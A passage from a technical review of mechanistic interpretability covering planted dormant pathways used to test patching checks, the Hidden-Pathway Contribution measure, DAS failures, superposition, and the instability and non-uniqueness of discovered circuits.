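By default, it flags any activation with $D$ above 2. It labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least a tenth of the original difference in score, and harmless otherwise. A flagged patch with a large effect therefore counts as pernicious even if it acts through the network's usual mechanism. The threshold of 2 is also very low for a large network. By the formula above, a typical sample from a 768-dimensional Gaussian has a distance of about 28, so nearly every natural activation would be flagged.

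Nobody could say how well such checks work without a set of interventions whose mechanism was already known.

### Planting pathways in pretrained models

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created such a set by adding dormant pathways to four pretrained models: Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-6.9B. They used an agreement task, in which the model continues phrases like "The keys near the cabinet" with "are" or "is", and a gender task, in which it continues sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she".

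Each planted unit reads the input $\tilde x$ of a later MLP along a direction $u$ and switches on only above a threshold:

$$a(x)=\max(0,\;u^{\top}\tilde x-b),\qquad b=\max_{\text{benchmark prompts}}u^{\top}\tilde x+\delta$$

The margin $\delta$ is between 0.05 and 0.8 standard deviations. Suppose the largest value along $u$ on any benchmark prompt is 2.0, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the margin is 0.2. The threshold is then 2.2, so the unit outputs zero on all of these prompts and doesn't affect the model's behaviour on them. An intervention that raises the value to 2.7 turns the unit on. Liu and Chen set the output weights so that exceeding the threshold by one standard deviation, as here, moves the logit difference by about 3.

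They planted 24 units at a time. Half read directions along which natural inputs varied a lot, so pushing a natural direction too far could trigger them. The other half read directions along which natural inputs hardly varied. Half of all 24 pushed towards one of the two answers, and the rest pushed in a random direction.

The pathways belong to four families, which differ in where the planted units send their output:

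- Silent pathways are new units that write straight to the output.
- Hijack pathways drive one existing neuron that has a large effect on the answer.
- Distributed pathways spread the same drive over 64 such neurons.
- In-range pathways spread it over 128 neurons and keep each of them within its natural range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

Liu and Chen ran every intervention twice, once with the planted pathways on and once with them off. Suppose an intervention produces the intended answer with a margin of 4 when the pathways are on. If the margin falls to 1 with them off, the pathways supplied more than half of the original margin, and the intervention counts as pathway-dominated. If the margin falls to −1, the intervention doesn't produce the intended answer without the pathways, and Liu and Chen call the result a wrong-mechanism success.

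### Hidden-Pathway Contribution

Liu and Chen's test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution (HPC), checks for unusual activity after the patched site. It doesn't require knowing where the pathways are.

1. Run natural prompts for each answer and record the range of every later MLP neuron at the final token, leaving out the most extreme 0.1% at each end.
2. Run the intervention and note which answer it produces.
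3. Run it again while holding each later neuron within its natural range for that answer. Work layer by layer, so that each layer responds to the corrected values before it.
4. Measure how much of the answer's margin disappears.

If $\mathrm{LD}$ is the logit difference after the intervention and $\mathrm{LD}_\Pi$ is its value with the neurons held in range, then

$$\mathrm{HPC}=\frac{\max\big(0,\;\mathrm{sign}(\mathrm{LD})(\mathrm{LD}-\mathrm{LD}_\Pi)\big)}{\text{median natural }|\mathrm{LD}|}$$

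For example, if the margin falls from 4 to 1 and a typical natural margin is 6, HPC is 0.5.

The same idea distinguishes the two patches in Grant and colleagues' small network. In natural class-A runs, $U_3$ is always zero. Holding it at zero lowers the first patch's score from 0.5 to 0. The second patch relies on a $U_1$ value of 0.25, which is within the natural range for $U_1$, and keeps its full score.

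Keeping each unit within its range does not prevent unusual combinations of values. In the same network, $U_1$ at 0.25 and $U_2$ at 0.5 are both ordinary values for class A, but no natural activation has both units on. Liu and Chen therefore tried a variant that first moves each layer's activity towards that of the 30 most similar natural runs with the same answer, then restricts each unit to its range.

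### Distance is misleading among successful patches

Liu and Chen scored each check by its AUC among successful interventions, which here is the chance that a wrong-mechanism success scores higher than a genuine one. The local distance below measures how far a patched activation lies from the flat surface that best fits its natural neighbours. The last column is for the variant that uses similar runs.

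| Model and task | Local distance, first three families | HPC, first three families | HPC, in-range | HPC with similar runs, in-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, gender | 0.35–0.40 | 0.83–0.87 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| GPT-2 small, agreement | 0.39–0.47 | 0.96–1.00 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Pythia-1.4B, gender | 0.35–0.38 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Pythia-1.4B, agreement | 0.50–0.54 | 0.88–0.93 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
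| Pythia-6.9B, gender | 0.34–0.43 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-6.9B, agreement | 0.59–0.62 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, gender | 0.21–0.31 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, agreement | 0.22–0.26 | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.85 |

Distance to the nearest natural activation did about as badly as the local distance. On the gender task, the two measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 across all four families, so wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small push can trigger a planted pathway that favours the right answer, while changing the answer through the network's own mechanism often takes a larger one.

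The same distances look more useful when unsuccessful interventions are included. The local distance then identified pathway-dominated interventions with an AUC of 0.53 to 0.84. Large pushes trigger more pathways, but many of these pushes fail to produce the intended answer, and experimenters usually draw conclusions from the interventions that succeed.

Mahalanobis distance and Grant and colleagues' classification procedure gave inconsistent results. Among successful interventions, results ranged from 0.28 to 0.82 for Mahalanobis distance and from 0.23 to 0.87 for the classification procedure, depending on the model, task and family. The procedure did better in an artificial network, where it wrongly flagged only 4% of harmless null-space divergences at a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful ones. Distances at the patched site wrongly flagged 93% to nearly 100% of the harmless ones.

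HPC scores high on the first three families partly because it nearly repeats the step Liu and Chen used to label the interventions. It holds units in their natural range, and a silent unit's natural range is zero, so HPC switches the unit off. Liu and Chen treat these families as a sanity check and the in-range family as the real test, where HPC does much worse except for GPT-2 on agreement. Comparing with similar runs helps in most cases, but none of the checks they tried is reliable for Qwen on the gender task.

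The results are also somewhat unstable, which the averages don't show. When Liu and Chen pooled GPT-2's gender interventions instead of averaging over experimental set-ups, HPC scored 0.68 to 0.77 on the first three families. When they repeated one set-up on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 to 66 and HPC's score fell from 0.86 to 0.76.

### Learned patches use the planted pathways

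Liu and Chen also trained DAS on the models that contained planted pathways. The table gives the percentage of DAS's successes that were pathway-dominated.

| Model | Gender, first three families | Gender, in-range | Agreement, first three families |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95 | 17 | 0.2–7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91 | 16 | 17–26 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97 | 6 | 46–47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100 | 25 | 47–76 |

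On the gender task, 81% to 100% of the successes ran mainly through pathways from the first three families, which no benchmark prompt activates. Even when DAS had learned its direction in the unmodified model, pushing up to four times as far as usual along that direction often triggered these pathways. In the two Pythia models, 39% to 63% of such successes on the gender task ran mainly through them.

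These figures are weak evidence of how often DAS goes wrong in an ordinary model, because Liu and Chen built the pathways to be easy to use. Each model had 24 planted units, half of which push directly towards an answer, and a modest push is enough to trigger them. DAS hardly used them for agreement in GPT-2, where the natural signal is strong. The shares are also far lower for in-range pathways, although those had ten times the strength before Liu and Chen limited each neuron to its range.

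Real networks, though, may have such shortcuts without planted units. Makelov and colleagues found a direction that worked even in an MLP with random weights. The planted pathways still show that accurate patches can rely almost entirely on activity that the test prompts never produce.

A change to the training objective mostly fixed this in GPT-2. Liu and Chen added a penalty to DAS for later MLP activity that departed from its natural pattern for the intended answer. The penalty applies after the patched site, unlike the counterfactual latent loss. On the gender task, it reduced the pathway-dominated share for the first three families from at least 98.5% to less than 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

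Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions that carry the natural signal: the 32 along which natural activations vary most, plus the one DAS had found in the unmodified model. Under this restriction, the penalty reduced the false successes but didn't eliminate them. On the gender task, it lowered DAS's success rate from 66% to 17% for hijack pathways, but only from 52.5% to 41% for silent pathways and from 34.5% to 30% for distributed ones. Of the remaining successes, 92% to 100% were still pathway-dominated.

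### How common wrong-mechanism successes are

Unmodified models have no labels, so Liu and Chen counted the successes with an HPC above 1, which means that holding later neurons in range removes more than a typical natural margin. These were at most 0.8% of successes for whole-activation patches, average difference vectors and DAS in GPT-2 and the Pythia models, and there were none in Qwen2.5-7B.

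In Pythia-6.9B, restricted DAS still succeeded 24% to 33% of the time, depending on the task, when only the direction of greatest variation and the original DAS direction were excluded. None of the 2,232 successes had an HPC above 1, although restricted DAS had seemed more likely to reveal dormant pathways. Liu and Chen think the natural signal probably extends over more directions than they excluded, which agrees with Wu and colleagues' argument about how networks represent information.

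In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the agreement task (32%) exceeded the threshold with one of the main directions excluded, and 47 of 155 (30%) did with four excluded. On the gender task, the corresponding counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All of these cases came from patches at the final token in layer 20. Whole-activation patches there produced none, and ordinary DAS produced 2 in 808.

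Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because nobody knows which mechanism produced the answers. Holding neurons in range can also trigger self-repair in later layers, which makes the lost margin hard to interpret. The unusual activity came from ordinary neurons that the patch had pushed beyond their normal values, not from dormant ones. When Liu and Chen restricted only neurons that are almost never active for the answer in question, no case exceeded the threshold.

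In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) provide indirect evidence that DAS often finds natural directions. They compared DAS with probes in two unmodified networks, Llama-2-7B and a small transformer trained on artificial sequences. In Llama, they patched one person's birth year into another's activation and measured the squared error in the predicted decade. The error was 13.7 without any patch, 6.4 with DAS, and 7.1 with a probe trained to predict the birth year under a penalty on large weights.

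The probe's direction was similar to the one DAS found. The probe learned only from natural activations, except that Emneby and colleagues chose the size of its penalty by how well the patches worked. Natural activations varied strongly along both directions. A purely dormant direction would not vary across natural inputs, so the one DAS found was not purely dormant. It could still be one of the mixed directions that Makelov and colleagues described, because the disconnected half of a mixed direction also varies.

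A low count in Liu and Chen's test is good evidence against only some kinds of pathway. When they applied the same threshold to successes known to come from the wrong mechanism in the models with planted pathways, it flagged 80% to 94% of those from the first three families but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways. The test would therefore have found almost nothing even if every success in an unmodified model had come through in-range pathways.

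The test also covers only MLP neurons at the final token. Tanyel and Ayvaz found that changes in where later heads attend accounted for more than half of DAS's excess effect inside the network. The test would miss the influence of these changes if every MLP neuron stayed within its range, which can happen even when heads attend differently.

The natural ranges also come from a narrow set of sentences, the agreement prompts, which combine 47 pairs of nouns with eight prepositions. A neuron that exceeds its range on these prompts may regularly reach the same value in other text. Recording the flagged Qwen neurons on a large sample of ordinary text would show whether their values are unusual for the model or only for these prompts. Even if each value were common, the combination might still not occur in any text.

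## Whether heads, neurons and directions are the right pieces

Holding a neuron within its usual range is a sensible test only if neurons are the right units to measure. Every experiment that removes, patches or forces a head, neuron or direction makes a similar assumption, and researchers disagree about whether it holds for any of these units.

Many think a trained network contains discrete mechanisms, which an intervention on the right parts can isolate. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sets three conditions for a mechanistic explanation: it must identify particular components or features, these must fit together into a circuit, and editing them must change the behaviour in the predicted way. Pruning gives some support to the view that networks contain discrete mechanisms, because a small part of a network can often do nearly as well as the whole.

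Others think the pieces are the analyst's choice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that circuits aren't the only way to model a network's internals. In the 1990s, for example, researchers sorted the hidden activations of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, into states. They described each network as a machine that moves from state to state. Each state is a region of the whole activation space, so researchers can't ablate it the way they ablate a head.

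If the division of a network into pieces is a choice, then whether a piece counts as dormant partly depends on that choice. A neuron that does nothing under one division can be part of an active component under another.

### Three features in two neurons

Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) cites superposition as a critical reason researchers had found so few local circuits in language models.

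Suppose a layer with two neurons has to represent three features. It can place their directions 120° apart:

$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\Big(-\tfrac12,\ \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad d_3=\Big(-\tfrac12,\ -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

If feature $i$ has strength $x_i$ and direction $d_i$, the neurons' activations are $h=x_1d_1+x_2d_2+x_3d_3$, and a later layer reads feature $i$ as $\max(0,\,d_i\cdot h)$. When only feature 1 is on, at full strength, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, so the readouts are 1, 0 and 0. This works as long as the features rarely occur together. If all three are on at full strength, their directions cancel and every readout is zero.

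The table gives the three readouts when one feature is on, with both neurons intact and with either one set to zero:

| Feature that is on | Intact | Neuron 1 ablated | Neuron 2 ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, ¾, 0 | 0, ¼, ¼ |
| 3 | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, ¾ | 0, ¼, ¼ |

Ablating neuron 1 erases feature 1 and leaves the others at three quarters of their strength. Ablating neuron 2 leaves feature 1 unchanged but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable. Neuron 2 therefore has no single role. It contributes nothing to feature 1, but it provides three quarters of the readout for features 2 and 3 and all the information that distinguishes them.

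On a dataset where only feature 1 occurs, neuron 2 is always zero and looks dormant. Forcing it to 1 when no feature is on gives feature 2 a readout of 0.87, and forcing it to −1 does the same for feature 3. An experimenter who tried only one of these values would mislabel the neuron as representing a single feature.

### What each unit gains and loses

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, distinguish three hypotheses about where a network stores information: in separate neurons, in linear subspaces (which can cut across many neurons), or in curved regions of the activation space. There is some evidence for each. For instance, some neurons have a clear meaning by themselves, and some studies have found concepts that no linear subspace captures.

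| Unit | Silencing it | Forcing it |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | Needs no training, but affects every feature that uses the neuron | May push several features at once |
| Attention head | Removes everything the head writes, including its other jobs | Needs a choice among many possible outputs |
| Learned direction | Can erase a feature spread over many neurons, but damages overlapping features | Can steer one concept, but may activate a dormant pathway |
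| Sparse-autoencoder feature | Can spare features that are off, but misses whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct | Can switch on a silent feature, but perhaps alongside features it never occurs with |
| Parameter component | Removes part of a weight matrix's work on every input | Scaling it up has no effect on inputs that don't engage it |

Using directions avoids the problem of choosing axes, but the directions can still overlap. In the two-neuron layer, removing everything along $d_2$ erases feature 2 but also reduces features 1 and 3 to three quarters of their strength. A sparse autoencoder can do better because it estimates which features are on before one is removed. If only feature 1 is on, the estimate for feature 2 is zero, so removing feature 2 changes nothing.

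The estimates are worse when features occur together. When features 1 and 2 are both fully on, each has a readout of only ½. If the autoencoder uses these readouts as its estimates, it subtracts $\tfrac12d_2$ to remove feature 2, which raises feature 1's readout to ¾ rather than the 1 it has when feature 2 is off.

Autoencoders also lose a good deal of information in large models. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment that replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an autoencoder with 16 million features. This raised the loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. A larger autoencoder can reduce the error, but it may also split one feature into many. In the extreme, it would assign a separate feature to every data point, which would explain very little.

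Heads have their own version of superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, predicts that many attention-related features are spread across several heads. For example, if one head writes $(1,1)$ and another writes $(1,-1)$, together they write $(2,0)$, a signal along only the first axis. Removing either head halves that signal and adds an unwanted one along the second axis. The paper also predicts that features are spread across layers, although an autoencoder trained on the residual stream might recover those, since the layers' outputs add up there.

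Parameter components divide up the weights instead of the activations. One can write a weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W=\sum_c a_c b_c^{\top}$$

If a weight matrix is written as a sum of components $a_c b_c^\top$, component $c$ adds $(b_c\cdot h)\,a_c$ to the output for an activation $h$, so it contributes nothing when $h$ is perpendicular to $b_c$. These components describe the computation more directly than activations do, but the same matrix can be split in more than one way. For example, the two-dimensional identity matrix is the sum of one component along each axis, but also of two components along any other pair of perpendicular directions. A method needs a rule for choosing among these splits, such as preferring the one that uses the fewest components on each input.

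### Removing related features together

A better unit might be a group of features. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026) traces the effects of all 4,065 active sparse-autoencoder features in one layer of Geneformer, a transformer that processes the genes of a single cell as tokens. Kendiukhov had earlier traced only 30 features per layer, chosen from those with the best biological labels. In the full trace, eight of the 20 features with the most downstream effects had no label, so choosing features by label would have missed them.

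He also removed features from the same biological pathway together and divided the joint effect by the sum of the separate effects. The median ratio was 0.74 for 20 pairs, and the average ratio was 0.59 for seven triplets. Of 5,000 measured effects on later features, 94.1% were subadditive, meaning the joint effect was smaller than the sum, and only seven were larger.

Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer is massively redundant, that the redundancy deepens with larger groups of features, and that no gates require several of these features at once, but the removal data don't support the last conclusion. Removing both inputs of an AND gate also has a subadditive effect, 0.5 times the sum of the separate effects, because removing either input already does all the damage. Joint effects larger than the sum are typical of OR gates, and of the name movers and their backups. Geneformer shows almost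 no such effects, which suggests that these features are not backups for one another.

A floor at zero could also make effects subadditive. If a later feature has a value of 1, can't go below zero, and falls by 0.8 when either of two earlier features is removed, removing both lowers it by 1 instead of 1.6. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is then 0.63, although neither earlier feature duplicates the other.

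The lower ratio for triplets doesn't show that redundancy deepens either. Suppose each of three features has an effect of 1 and each pair has an effect of 1.5, close to the average in these triplets, so every pair overlaps by 0.5. With no further interaction, removing all three would have an effect of $3-3\times0.5=1.5$, a ratio of 0.5, which is lower than the observed 0.59. The one triplet that mixed two pathways had a ratio of 0.56, so the pattern may have little to do with shared biological function.

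### One behaviour, many circuits

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests identify only one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly when the rest of the network was removed. On average, each of these circuits had 536 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

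Even one neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is the sum of its two binary inputs, so it can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count both 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. The activations give us no reason to prefer either cut-off.

Méloux and colleagues also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that responded to interventions as an algorithm's variables would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but did not bring it down to one.

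These counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits that differ by one harmless connection are counted separately. But this can't explain how two different algorithms both matched the same network perfectly.

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search on new data and compare the results. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) redrew their prompts at random 100 times and measured the overlap between the circuits they found. They divided the number of connections two circuits share by the number that appear in at least one of them, so two ten-connection circuits that share seven score 7/13, or 0.54. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.561, below the 0.8 they tentatively propose as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

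Part of the instability comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 small, the exact effect of patching a connection varied between prompts, with a standard deviation about half its mean. Gradient estimates were even noisier. However, many of the circuits reproduced the model's answers poorly, so their instability is weak evidence about whether the model has a stable mechanism. On average, circuits from the redrawn prompts gave a different answer from the full model 44% of the time. Circuits found in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with seven different search settings on the IOI task disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts.

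Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reduced some of this instability with a better way to score connections. Gradient searches often multiply a connection's total change by the average gradient along the path from one prompt to the other. The new score multiplies each small change by the gradient at that point and adds up the results. Suppose a connection's value stays at 0 for the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, and rises to 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0. The old score is 1 and the new one is 0. When the prompts changed, circuits found with the new score overlapped at least as much as those found with the old one.

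The sentence template made a larger difference. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no connections. In one case, an intervention using a circuit that promoted plural verbs in one sentence promoted singular verbs in another. A connection that looks dormant on one template may therefore affect the answer on another. The earlier variance study had found a fairly high overlap of 0.799 between circuits for paraphrased prompts, but it did not paraphrase the agreement prompts.

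Wu, Tonin and Cevher suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. This would make tasks measurable, but it would also make it true by definition that each task has one circuit.

### When the score prefers the worse circuit

A search can also find a good circuit and then reject it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran four search methods on IOI and three other tasks in pretrained language models. They compared pairs of circuits of the same size, scoring each circuit by its KL divergence from the full model on one set of prompts and by its answers on another. With resampling, the circuit with the lower KL divergence gave worse answers in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the search method.

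They attribute many of these errors to what they call context distortion. The test ablates everything outside the circuit, so the components inside receive inputs they wouldn't normally get. A circuit that tolerates these inputs may therefore score higher than one that reproduces the model's behaviour more closely.

To test this, Geng and colleagues chose 100 pairs that the score had ranked wrongly and restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits. For 96 pairs, they found a restoration that corrected the ranking, and each correction also held on new prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections outside the circuits was enough.

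These results are good evidence that a circuit's score depends on signals from outside it, but it is unclear how much this matters in practice. With resampling, the wrongly chosen circuit was less than two percentage points worse on average. KL divergence and the share of right answers measure different things, so we should expect them to disagree sometimes. The researchers also tried up to 50 restorations per case. Running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how easily a restoration can reverse any ranking.

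Zero ablation caused more serious errors. Geng and colleagues edited a published circuit to make alternatives for a task that requires choosing a later year. The KL score ranked the worse circuit as better in 53.4% of pairs, with an average loss of 25.5 percentage points.

### Maps that fit any algorithm to any network

One response is to start from an algorithm and test whether the network implements it. Causal abstraction formalizes this test with a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The network passes if changing its activations has the same effect as changing the matching variables. Distributed alignment search (DAS) normally restricts the map to rotations of the activation space. Sutter and colleagues proved that without some such restriction, and under certain assumptions, any network passes the test for any algorithm.

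Their theorem applies to any algorithm for a task and any network that solves it, under four further assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as all finite strings of text can.
- Every layer keeps different inputs distinct.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's steps.

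Because every input leaves a distinct activation, a map with no limit on its complexity can assign each activation the values that the algorithm's variables would have for that input. It can then pair each combination of values with an activation that leads to the required answer, even if the network never computed any of those variables.

Sutter and colleagues then trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Their algorithm for the IOI task had one variable, the order in which the names appear. A flexible, non-linear map matched this algorithm to networks with random weights on 100% of test interventions. It also worked, though less accurately, on trained models too small to have learned the task. A linear map matched almost perfectly only in the fully trained 410-million-parameter model, and its accuracy rose roughly as the model's own performance improved.

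The flexible maps did badly when the test prompts used names that hadn't appeared in training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore reveal that a map has mostly memorised its examples. But restricting maps to linear ones doesn't guarantee a faithful result, since even in an MLP with random weights, DAS found a direction that worked, including on new names.

### A claim that depends on the chosen tests

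These results rule out the idea that a successful intervention reveals *the* mechanism without further assumptions. A claim about a mechanism can still be testable if it names the inputs and interventions it covers. In causal abstraction, the requirement is roughly

$$\tau\big(N_I(x)\big)=A_{\omega(I)}(x)\qquad\text{for every } x\in D \text{ and } I\in\mathcal I$$

Here $N_I(x)$ is the network's state on input $x$ after intervention $I$, and $\tau$ translates that state into the algorithm's variables. $A_{\omega(I)}(x)$ gives the algorithm's variables after the matching intervention. The researcher chooses the inputs $D$, the interventions $\mathcal I$ and the map $\tau$. Once those are fixed, whether the network satisfies the equation is a matter of fact.

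The standby network, in which unit B takes over when unit A is removed, shows how much depends on the choice of interventions. With the input on, two accounts of this network make these predictions:

| Intervention | "Only A matters" | "B stands by for A" | Actual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B removed | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A removed | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If $\mathcal I$ contains only the removal of B, both accounts fit the results. Adding the removal of A refutes the account in which only A matters. B is silent in the intact network under both accounts, so they differ only in what they predict about a damaged network.

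Whether several surviving explanations are a problem depends on their use. Méloux and colleagues note that someone who only wants to predict or control a model might accept any explanation that lets them do so. They compare this with classical mechanics, which has two standard formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. To narrow the choice, they suggest moving closer to full causal abstraction, which requires an explanation to account for all of the network's states, whereas the usual accuracy score compares only outputs. It also requires causal evidence for leaving a component out.

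A claim about a mechanism should therefore specify:

- the inputs, including the sentence templates
- the units, and the kind of map allowed from activations to variables
- the algorithm, with predictions for its internal variables as well as the output
- the interventions, including which components change together and to what values
- the evidence that the components left out make no difference under those interventions
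- the error allowed, and the new inputs or interventions that could refute the claim

"Head 10.6 is a backup" leaves out which prompts were used, which heads were removed and what was measured. Gong and colleagues tested a more specific claim and found that, on IOI prompts from one template, removing the three name movers raises head 10.6's direct contribution to the logit difference.
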